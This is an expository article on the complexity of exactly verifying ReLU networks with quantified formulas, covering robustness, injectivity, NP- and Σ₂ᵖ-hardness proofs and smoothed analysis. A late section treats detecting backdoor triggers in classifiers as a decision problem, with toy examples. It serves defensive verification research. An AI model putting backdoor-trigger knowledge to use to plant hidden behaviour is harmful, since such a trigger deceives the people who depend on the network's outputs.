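# Exact verification of neural networks with quantified formulas: its complexity, and what approximation and restricted attack families still guarantee

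## What does it mean to verify a neural network with a quantified formula?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematically that a neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in some range. Testing can check only finitely many inputs, and a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many, so a proof has to treat the network as a mathematical object. The first difficulty is stating the requirement. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and, as Bollig remarks in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), anyone who could would probably not need the network. Other requirements can be stated exactly, for example that a small change to an image should not alter its label, or that a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender. These requirements concern all inputs, or all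 pairs of inputs, so they can be written as logical formulas with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). Verifying the network then means deciding whether the formula is true.

### A network worked by hand

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes Ax + b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. The weight matrix A and bias vector b have rational entries. In a ReLU network, the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, though the last layer often omits it. The network computes the composition of its layers, a function from ℝᵐ to ℝⁿ.

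One of Bollig's examples has two inputs, three hidden units and one output, with every bias equal to zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

On the input (3, 5), the hidden units take the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. On (4, −2), they take the values 6, 0 and 2, and the output is 4. Both times the output is the larger input, and we can verify with a short argument that this holds for all real x₁ and x₂. The difference h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ whatever the sign of x₂, and h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. So y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂).

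The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which units are on and which are off. For (3, 5), only h₂ is on, and for (4, −2), h₁ and h₃ are on. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the network reduces to a linear expression, which is y = x₂ for the first pattern and y = x₁ for the second. This is why every ReLU network is piecewise linear.

Bollig also gives a network of the same shape that approximates the maximum with less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Its outputs are 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). A tester would find all three within 1 of the true maximum, but the network does not stay that close on every input. In the region where its first two units are on and its third is off, the output is −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07, which falls further below x₂ as x₂ grows. At (4, 400) the output is about 398.93,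 more than 1 below the maximum.

### A language for properties

Most such requirements can be written in linear real arithmetic. Its variables range over the real numbers, and its terms are sums of rational constants and rational multiples of variables. Formulas compare terms with ≤ and combine the comparisons with "not", "or" and ∃. Other symbols are abbreviations, so ∀x φ is short for "there is no x for which φ fails". The logic has no products of variables. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) contrasts y = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 7, which is linear, with y = 5x₁·x₂ − 3, which is not. This restriction limits the choice of distance. The max norm (the largest change in any coordinate) and the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes) can both be expressed in linear arithmetic, but Euclidean distance needs squares. Linear real arithmetic is decidable,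 meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is true, and the restriction keeps the effort moderate by the standards of logic.

Bollig's specification language NNL (neural network logic) extends linear real arithmetic with one kind of atomic formula, N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ), which holds when the network N maps those inputs to those outputs. For ReLU networks this adds convenience and no expressive power, because the new formula unfolds into linear arithmetic unit by unit. For the unit h₁ above, the unfolded part is

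(x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ > 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂)

Two more such clauses for h₂ and h₃, the equation for y, and an ∃ for the three hidden values complete the translation. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the network's size. The formula stays linear because the weights appear in it as constants.

Robustness around a point is the property that people check most often. For the max network at the point (3, 5), with a tolerance of 1 on both sides, it reads

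∀x₁, x₂, y ( N(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ 2 < x₁ < 4 ∧ 4 < x₂ < 6 ⇒ 4 < y < 6 )

and it is true, since moving both inputs by less than 1 moves the larger of them by less than 1. For an image classifier, which computes one score per class, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the usual version: every image within max-norm distance ε of the original must still get its highest score in the correct class.

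Injectivity, the property that two different inputs never share an output, mentions the network twice:

∀x, x′, y ( N(x) = y ∧ N(x′) = y ⇒ x = x′ )

The max network fails it, because (3, 5) and (4, 5) both give 5. The formula still has only one kind of quantifier at the front, like the formula for robustness.

Surjectivity, the property that every output value is reachable, needs both kinds of quantifier: ∀y ∃x N(x) = y. It holds for the max network, because the input (y, y) produces y. Here x can depend on y because ∃x comes after ∀y. The reversed sentence, ∃x ∀y N(x) = y, is false for every network, because it requires a single input to produce every number. Each switch between ∀ and ∃ in a formula's sequence of quantifiers is called an alternation.

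Some formulas alternate quantifiers only because of how they are written. Bollig's formula for permutation invariance (reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged) begins with ∀x ∃y, but y is the network's output on x. Since x determines y, an equivalent formula uses only ∀. In the formula for surjectivity, however, the ∃ requires a search for an input that produces a given output.

All of these formulas can refer to the function a network computes but not to its internal structure, such as the number of units, so two networks that compute the same function satisfy the same formulas.

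### Truth, satisfiability and the search for a counterexample

The formula N(x₁, x₂) = 7 is neither true nor false until x₁ and x₂ have values, because these variables are free, meaning that no quantifier binds them. A formula is satisfiable if some values of its free variables make it true. For the max network, N(x₁, x₂) = 7 is satisfiable because (7, 0) makes it true. A formula with no free variables is called a sentence, and it is either true or false. A formula is satisfiable exactly when the sentence formed by putting an ∃ in front of it for each free variable is true.

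Free variables are useful when somebody wants the answer itself as well as a yes or no. Grohe and colleagues take the case of a customer whose credit application a received a low score F(a) and who asks for the smallest change that would get it approved. With approval at a score above 0.9, their formula is

F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀z ( F(z) > 0.9 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(z, a) )

and the values of x that satisfy it are the closest approved applications. The example also shows how literal a formula is. ReLU networks are continuous, so any application scoring strictly above 0.9 leaves room for another one slightly closer to a, and the formula as written has no solution. Replacing > by ≥ repairs it, provided that some application reaches 0.9.

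Verification tools rely on the link between truth and satisfiability. A typical specification has the form "for every x that meets the input condition φ, the output N(x) meets the output condition ψ". It is true exactly when the following sentence is false:

∃x ( x meets φ ∧ N(x) violates ψ )

A tool therefore receives the condition inside the brackets and looks for a solution. Brix and colleagues explain that the field took its terms from solvers for Boolean logic. "SAT" means that a counterexample exists and the property fails; "UNSAT" means the property holds. The query for the claim that the near-max network stays within 1 of the maximum is SAT, because (4, 400) is a solution. For injectivity, a solution is a pair of different inputs with the same output.

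The same approach helps much less with surjectivity, whose negation is ∃y ∀x N(x) ≠ y. A counterexample is a number that the network outputs for no input, so confirming one requires proving a statement about all inputs. This is easy for −1 and the one-unit network y = ReLU(x), whose output is never negative, but for a large network it is itself a verification problem.

### Classes of questions

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows, in the worst case, with the length of the input. Here the input is the network, including its weights, and the formula. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length.

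NP contains questions of the form "is there a …?" for which a proposed answer is short and quick to check. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible group. The question "Is there an input in this region that produces a forbidden output?" is of the same kind, and for ReLU networks it is NP-complete in the sense explained below.

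Co-NP contains the complements of NP problems, which ask whether no object of a given kind exists. A single counterexample proves that the answer is no, but a yes may have no short proof. Deciding whether a network is robust or injective is in co-NP.

Questions with one alternation of quantifiers belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᵖ contains those of the form "is there a u such that for every v …?", and Π₂ᵖ contains those of the form "for every u, is there a v …?", where u and v are short and the remaining condition is quick to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a practical Σ₂ᵖ question, which is whether a network has a backdoor. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, which forces one particular class whatever the rest of the image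 shows. The question is therefore whether there is a patch such that every image carrying it lands in that class. A toy version for the max network is whether some value t for x₁ makes the output at least 5 for every x₂, and t = 5 does. For a realistic network, even checking one proposed trigger is a co-NP question. Surjectivity has the ∀∃ form of Π₂ᵖ, and each further alternation leads one level up.

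The class ∃ℝ contains problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, give the example ∃x, y ( x < y ∧ x² = 2 ). This sentence is true, but every solution has x = √2 or x = −√2, and neither is a fraction. Larger systems can have solutions with no known short description that a checker could verify quickly, which is the obstacle to placing ∃ℝ inside NP. Linear constraints avoid this obstacle because, if they have a solution, they have one in fractions short enough to write down. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, and every problem in ∃ℝ is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Schaefer and colleagues could not rule out that NP and ∃ℝ are equal, but they report that researchers usually consider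 it unlikely.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for all the others. Proving that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm would also require proving P ≠ NP, which was still open in December 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations built from additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof's technique does not extend to the traditional classes. Hardness results for verification therefore include a condition such as "unless P = NP". They also concern the worst case, and Fortnow notes that solvers could do well on the problems people actually have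 even if P ≠ NP.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false specification. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns "holds" or "fails" on every instance. (This is unrelated to completeness for a complexity class.) Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

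A program can search for counterexamples by adversarial attack, adjusting an input until the network makes an error. Such a program can be sound if it answers "unknown" when the search finds none. It is not complete, because a failed search does not imply that the property holds, as Brix and colleagues stress. If it answers "holds" after a failed search, it is not sound either.

The two definite answers also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. No single input can confirm the answer "holds", so trust in it depends on the soundness of the verifier. VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Brix and colleagues describe, settled contradictions between tools by majority vote in 2021. From 2022, it required a tool that reported a violation to supply a concrete counterexample. A tool that failed to do so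 lost 100 points, while a correct answer earned 10.

### Three senses of "every alternative network"

The variables of NNL stand for numbers, and the network is a fixed part of the formula. Bollig mentions in a footnote that variables for networks would be possible, but omits them to keep the notation simple. Some questions need network variables, and the phrase "for every other network" then has three meanings.

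A quantified formula can refer to replacement networks of bounded size. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a large network N₁ with a smaller one, N₂. If both are given, the specification is an ordinary ∀ sentence stating that the two choose the same class on every relevant input. If N₂ is not given, the engineer is asking whether some network with at most k units agrees with N₁ on every input, which is an ∃∀ question. A negative answer means that every network with at most k units differs from N₁ on some input. For the max network, we can prove this by hand when the replacement has one hidden layer of two units. Each unit bends the function along one line, and max(x₁, x₂) bends only where x₁ = x₂. Any unit that contributes would have to bend there, so the output would depend only on x₁ − x₂. But max(1, 1) and max(2, 2) differ, even though x₁ − x₂ is zero in both cases.

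A formula can also quantify over a network's weights, to cover altered copies of the same network. Wurm's motivating cases are attacks that flip bits in memory, radiation in avionics and space electronics, and analog chips whose components vary. Each weight may lie anywhere within a tolerance of its nominal value, and the safety question is whether every such copy behaves acceptably on every input. The quantifier prefix is ∀∀, with no alternation, but the formula is no longer linear. For example, let the max network's output weight on h₁ be 1 + d instead of 1. Wherever x₁ > x₂, the output becomes x₁ + d·(x₁ − x₂), which multiplies the unknown d by the unknown inputs. Expressing this requires the nonlinear real arithmetic associated with ∃ℝ, and a query language that allows products of variables, such as the full language of Grohe and colleagues.

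Finally, the alternative network may be an adversary, a network A that reads an input x and returns a perturbation A(x) designed to make N err on x + A(x). Requiring N to withstand every adversary on every input is often equivalent to requiring ordinary robustness, because an adversary whose weights are all zero adds its bias to every input, so every fixed perturbation is produced by some adversary. Resistance to a family of adversaries is weaker than robustness when the family leaves some perturbations out, for example because it contains only networks that came from a particular training procedure. Quantifying over networks also makes a difference when the question is whether one adversary of limited size defeats N on every input, which is an ∃∀ question about A and x. Each input may have a successful perturbation even if no single network of, say, twenty units can produce them all.

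## Why is it hard to check even one fixed network?

The search for a counterexample is called reachability when linear inequalities describe both the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Its formula uses only existential quantifiers (∃), so it is the simplest verification problem for a network, and it is already NP-complete.

### A short proof for every yes answer

The natural proof of a yes answer is the counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of that name, used this argument to place reachability in NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out that the argument is incomplete because inputs are real numbers, and it does not rule out a network whose counterexamples all have too many digits for a checker to read in polynomial time.

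Their own proof guesses the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Guess which units are on and which are off.
2. Fix the units in this pattern, which makes the network linear.
3. Write down the input condition, the linear network and the output condition as one system, and add for each unit the inequality that gives its weighted sum the guessed sign.
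4. Solve the system. It is a linear program, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for linear programs.

The max network from the previous section has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂) and y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 4, and outputs of 3 or more are forbidden. If we guess that h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, the output becomes y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. The linear program's constraints are then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, 3 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≤ 4, and (3, 1) satisfies them. If only outputs of 5 or more are forbidden, this pattern requires both x₁ ≥ 5 and x₁ ≤ 4, and the other seven patterns have no solution either.

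The same proof closes the gap in the 2017 argument. Solvable linear constraints always have a short solution, so any network that has a counterexample has a short one.

### A network that counts true clauses

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins three literals with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause in a given list true. The proof turns any such list into a network and a reachability question with the same answer.

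Wurm gives a clean version of the network. Each variable a becomes one real input, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Four ReLU units compute a value for the literal a and a value for its negation:

value of a = 2·ReLU(a − ½) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)

value of ¬a = 2·ReLU(½ − a) − 2·ReLU(−a)

The first value is 0 up to a = ½, rises to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. The second is 1 up to a = 0, falls to 0 at a = ½ and stays there. For each clause, two more units compute ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps the sum s of the three literal values at 1. The output M is the sum of the clause values. With n variables and m clauses, the network needs 4n + 2m + 1 units.

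For the formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), that makes 19 units. The table shows what the network computes on five inputs. The last column gives the number of true clauses after rounding each input value to 0 or 1, with ½ rounded down.

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Output M | True clauses after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
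| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| (½, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On inputs of 0 and 1, the network counts true clauses exactly. An input of ½ gives both a literal and its negation the value 0, which no truth assignment can do. In the fourth row, the network therefore doesn't count the second clause, which a = 0 would have made true.

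Fractional inputs cannot raise M above what 0/1 inputs reach. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its three literals already had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause adds nothing to M. Every other clause adds at most 1. M is therefore never larger than the number in the last column, and it reaches m exactly when some assignment makes all m clauses true. The eight clauses that three variables allow, one for each way of placing the negations, are an unsatisfiable example. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the maximum of M is 7.

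The reachability question "Is there an input with M ≥ m?" thus has the same answer as the 3-SAT question, and building the network takes only linear time. So if P ≠ NP, every exact algorithm needs more than polynomial time in the worst case. But the networks people train are unlike those built from logical formulas. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although such a network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns.

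### The 2017 construction and its repair

Katz and colleagues had also reduced 3-SAT to reachability, with a simpler clause unit, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s adds a for a plain literal and 1 − a for a negated one. This works if every input is 0 or 1, but linear inequalities on the inputs cannot exclude the numbers in between. The construction therefore had an extra part for each input x, which computed

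ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε. The output condition required this value to lie between 0 and ε, and the paper's claim was that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange tried x = 2ε. Both terms are 0 there, so the input passes, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 does.

If all three inputs for the eight-clause formula are ½, every literal is worth ½ and every clause has s = 1.5. The network therefore counts all eight clauses as true, even though no assignment satisfies the formula.

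Nobody doubted the theorem itself, and Katz and colleagues repaired this part of the reduction in a later, extended version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange's own repair uses ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They then looked for the simplest networks that remain hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough:

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − s)

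The first sum runs over the n inputs, each between 0 and 1, and uses two ReLU units per input. The second runs over the clauses. The question is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second then subtracts 1 for each false clause. For the three-clause formula above, (0, 1, 0) gives 1.5, which is n/2, and (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5.

Sälzer and Lange give a deeper construction in which all weights and biases are −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive rationals. This addresses the objection that trained networks rarely contain only the weights −1, 0, ½ and 1.

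### Equivalence, monotonicity and non-interference

A verifier has to answer the opposite question, whether all allowed inputs avoid the forbidden outputs, and that question is co-NP-complete. The clause-counting network gives the same result for several other properties with very little extra work. Wurm adds one unit to it:

g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it is satisfiable, g equals 1 at a satisfying assignment and 0 at the input (½, …, ½).

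Two networks are *equivalent* if they compute the same function. The network g is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

*Non-interference* is a requirement from computer security that the output not depend on secret inputs. If all inputs are secret, the network must be constant, and g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The input ½ is needed because, when a formula is true under every assignment, g equals 1 on all inputs made of zeros and ones and takes other values only on fractional inputs.

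*Monotonicity* means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises, as regulators require of some credit scores. Suppose we add an input t between 0 and 1 and make the new output ReLU(g − t). At a satisfying assignment, the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 0 for every t, so it never falls.

All three properties are also in co-NP. A violation consists of one or two inputs, so the earlier argument extends to two copies of a network side by side, where we guess a pattern for each copy and solve one linear program. Wurm proves the same for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute such as gender never changes the predicted class. In practice, the proofs let us use a tool that decides equivalence to decide non-interference, by giving it two copies of the network that share their public inputs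 and have separate secret ones. Wurm adds that exact non-interference is usually the wrong property to check in a trained network, because the network will fail it by a tiny margin whenever the secret correlates with anything in the training data.

Injectivity and surjectivity, the two remaining examples from the previous section, are also at this level in their basic forms. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that injectivity is co-NP-complete for a single layer of ReLU units. Surjectivity has the prefix ∀∃, but for networks with one output it is easier than the prefix suggests. Such a network is surjective exactly when, with all biases set to zero, its output is positive at one point and negative at another. Two points are therefore enough to prove surjectivity, which puts the problem in NP, and the same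 paper proves it NP-hard. For the max network, whose biases are already zero, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are two such points.

That paper also shows that shrinking the input region does not remove the hardness. Verification stays co-NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output for any set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball. Networks without biases show why. Halving the input halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin.

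### Few units or few inputs

Sälzer and Lange note that reachability takes polynomial time if we put a fixed limit on the number of ReLU units. Each activation pattern requires solving one linear program, so a network with k ReLU units needs at most 2ᵏ linear programs, or 1,024 for ten units, however many inputs it has.

Limiting the number of inputs helps because it limits how many patterns of on and off units can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) conceivable patterns occur on regions with any area. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs on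 each. Its running time is polynomial in the number of units if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. The number of regions grows steeply with the number of inputs, and a hundred units can produce about 79 million regions with five inputs and about 19 trillion with ten.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar bound for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. Any ReLU network can be translated into this form, because every continuous piecewise linear function has it, but they warn against relying on this to verify ReLU networks in general. The lattice needs a linear function for each different linear piece of the network, and some deep networks have exponentially many, so the translation itself can take exponential time.

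For deeper networks, the number of regions is at most about n^((ℓ−1)d), where n is the largest number of units in a hidden layer, ℓ the number of layers including the output layer, and d the number of inputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether any method can do much better than checking every region. Ideally, the exponential part of its running time would depend only on d. Such an algorithm exists for checking whether a single layer is injective, with a running time of (d + 1)^d times a polynomial. For five inputs, the exponential factor is 7,776, however many units the layer has.

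For verification, the answer is very probably no, even with one hidden layer. The reduction from 3-SAT cannot show this, because it uses one input per variable, so a large formula needs many inputs. Froese and colleagues instead reduce from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, with every two joined by an edge. Their network has one input per colour, however large the graph is, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour.

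The construction numbers the nodes so that each pair has a different sum. Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes have 4 and 8, and the edges are 1–4 and 2–8. The four red-blue pairs then have the sums 5, 9, 6 and 10. The network adds up narrow spikes of height 1, which lie at x = 1 and x = 2 for the red input, at y = 4 and y = 8 for the blue input, and along x + y = 5 and x + y = 10 for the two edges. It outputs 3 on (1, 4) but only 2 on (1, 8), because no edge has the sum 9. In general, with k colors, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains k nodes, one of each color, that are all connected to each other. Otherwise it stays at least 1 below that value.

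The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, the exponent on the network's size in the running time of every exact algorithm grows in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible method. With unlimited depth, reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, so having few inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. The single input can encode many choices as its digits, and successive layers can extract the digits one at a time and pass them to a network that evaluates the formula.

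### Random noise on the weights

All these constructions depend on carefully chosen weights, so a little noise might eliminate the hard cases. Something similar is true of the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time on specially built examples but is fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains the difference. It takes the worst possible instance, changes every number slightly at random, and averages the running time over these changes. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial.

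*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks whose weights and biases each receive independent Gaussian noise and are then rounded and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. It proves that if a sound and complete verifier had polynomial average running time for every starting network, randomised algorithms with a small chance of error could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), even for networks with one hidden layer.

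The clause-counting network would not work with such noise, because its maximum output is m for a satisfiable formula and can be m − 1 for an unsatisfiable one, and small errors in thousands of weights can add up to more than 1. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian's network has four ReLU units per clause, and its maximum output is exactly a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

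With 600 clauses, the maximum is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 for the other kind. The threshold is halfway between, at 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on each side. Soltanalian's bounds imply that the combined noise in all the weights moves the output by at most about 5.4 on average. The margin and this noise bound both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin stays larger at any network size. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

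A numerical experiment in the same paper illustrates why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 small networks, or blocks, of 32 ReLU units each and measured how much noise the combination could tolerate before the bound stopped guaranteeing the answer in half of the trials. As the number of blocks rose from one to 128, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 when every block contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

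In this theorem, an adversary still chooses the worst-case starting network, and the noise does not change the input region or the threshold. Soltanalian notes that fast exact algorithms remain possible for networks that are monotone, have a fixed number of inputs, have only a few units that can switch within the input region, or have a wide margin around the threshold after training.

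## What does each further alternation of quantifiers cost?

Each further alternation of quantifiers over inputs raises the worst-case complexity of verifying a specification by at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and by exactly one level for several questions about security and explanation. The upper bound comes from a 1985 theorem about linear real arithmetic.

### Sontag's theorem

In a sentence with all its quantifiers at the front, a block is an unbroken run of quantifiers of the same kind. The prefix ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∀y has two blocks and one alternation. Sontag (1985) proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* that, for every fixed k, deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k blocks is complete for a class at level k of the polynomial hierarchy. The class is Σₖᵖ if the first block is ∃ and Πₖᵖ if it is ∀. For k = 1, these classes are NP and co-NP.

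Hardness is easier to prove than membership. Adding the condition x = 0 ∨ x = 1 for each variable turns a quantified Boolean formula into a sentence of linear real arithmetic. Deciding quantified Boolean formulas with k quantifier blocks is the standard complete problem for level k of the polynomial hierarchy, so deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k blocks is at least as hard.

Membership is harder to see, because the hierarchy allows quantifiers only over short strings, while a real number can have infinitely many digits. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, had already shown that a sentence keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of fractions. For example, in ∃x (x > 1 ∧ 3x < 4), the truth of the two conditions changes only at 1 and 4/3, so it is enough to test those two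 points, one point between them, such as 7/6, one point below 1, and one above 4/3.

The number of digits these fractions need depends on the number of blocks. Eliminating one block can make the numbers in the remaining conditions longer by a polynomial factor. After a fixed number of eliminations, their length is still polynomial in the length of the sentence. But the growth compounds, so if the number of blocks grows with the sentence, the numbers can become exponentially long. Ferrante and Rackoff's procedure for sentences with any number of alternations uses memory exponential in the length of the sentence.

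### Hidden units and the quantifier prefix

To apply the theorem to a network, Wurm translates the network unit by unit, as in the first section, into a formula G(x, h, y). G is true exactly when h and y are the hidden values and output that the network computes on x. It contains no quantifiers, and its length is proportional to the size of the network. The same translation works for any piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients, such as a step function.

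The hidden values still need quantifiers, and a careless choice adds an alternation. Take the toy backdoor question for the max network: is there a value t for x₁ that makes the output at least 5 for every x₂? If we continue with "and there are hidden values such that …", the prefix becomes ∃∀∃, which has three blocks. As with permutation invariance in the first section, the extra alternation comes only from the wording, and we can also write

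∃t ∀x₂ ∀h ∀y ( G(t, x₂, h, y) ⇒ y ≥ 5 )

which has two. In an ∃ block, the hidden values take ∃ and the implication becomes "and". They can always join the block of the inputs that determine them, so the formula has no more blocks than the property itself.

Together with Sontag's theorem, this gives Wurm's membership lemma: a property with k blocks of quantifiers over inputs lies in Σₖᵖ or Πₖᵖ, depending on its first quantifier. Triggers and perturbations count as inputs because they only replace input values or add to them, which keeps the formula linear.

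Adding variables to the same quantifier block does not raise a problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy. One of Wurm's privacy properties, inversion resistance, concerns whether an output reveals the input behind it. The formal question is whether any two inputs whose outputs fall in a given region lie within δ of each other. Its quantifier prefix is ∀x ∀x′, and Wurm proves it co-NP-complete, like ordinary robustness.

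The lemma gives only an upper bound. Surjectivity, for example, has the prefix ∀∃, but it is NP-complete for networks with one output, as the previous section explained. The claim in Wurm's introduction that a property lies at the level its prefix dictates "and nowhere else" is therefore too strong. We need a separate hardness proof to show that an alternation makes a property harder.

### Finding a backdoor trigger

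Wurm gives such a proof for backdoor triggers. An instance consists of a ReLU network, the input positions that a patch covers, a finite list of allowed values for each of those positions, linear constraints on the rest of the input, and a target class. The question is whether some patch makes the network output the target class on every allowed input.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) uses a second definition of Σ₂ᵖ, which makes membership easiest to see. The class contains the problems that a guess-and-check procedure can solve in polynomial time with an oracle, a subroutine that answers any co-NP question in one step. Here the procedure guesses the patch and uses the oracle to check whether the network assigns every input carrying it to the target class.

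For hardness, Wurm starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Given a list of m clauses over two groups of variables, u and v, is there an assignment to u that no assignment to v can extend to make all the clauses true? The clause-counting network from the previous section translates this into a trigger question:

- The score of class 1 is the network's output M.
- The score of class 2 is the constant m − ½, and class 2 is the target.
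- The patch covers the inputs for u, each of which may be 0 or 1.
- The inputs for v may be any real numbers.

A patch forces class 2 exactly when M stays below m − ½ for every v. By the rounding argument in the previous section, this is true exactly when no v makes all the clauses true. So the patches that force class 2 are exactly the assignments that solve the original problem.

Take the formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) again, with a patch that covers a and b. The threshold is 2.5.

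| Patch (a, b) | M at c = 0 | M at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

Every row contains a 3, so each patch fails on some input and the network has no trigger. Adding the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c) raises the threshold to 3.5. The patch (1, 1) then gives M = 3 for both values of c, so it is a trigger.

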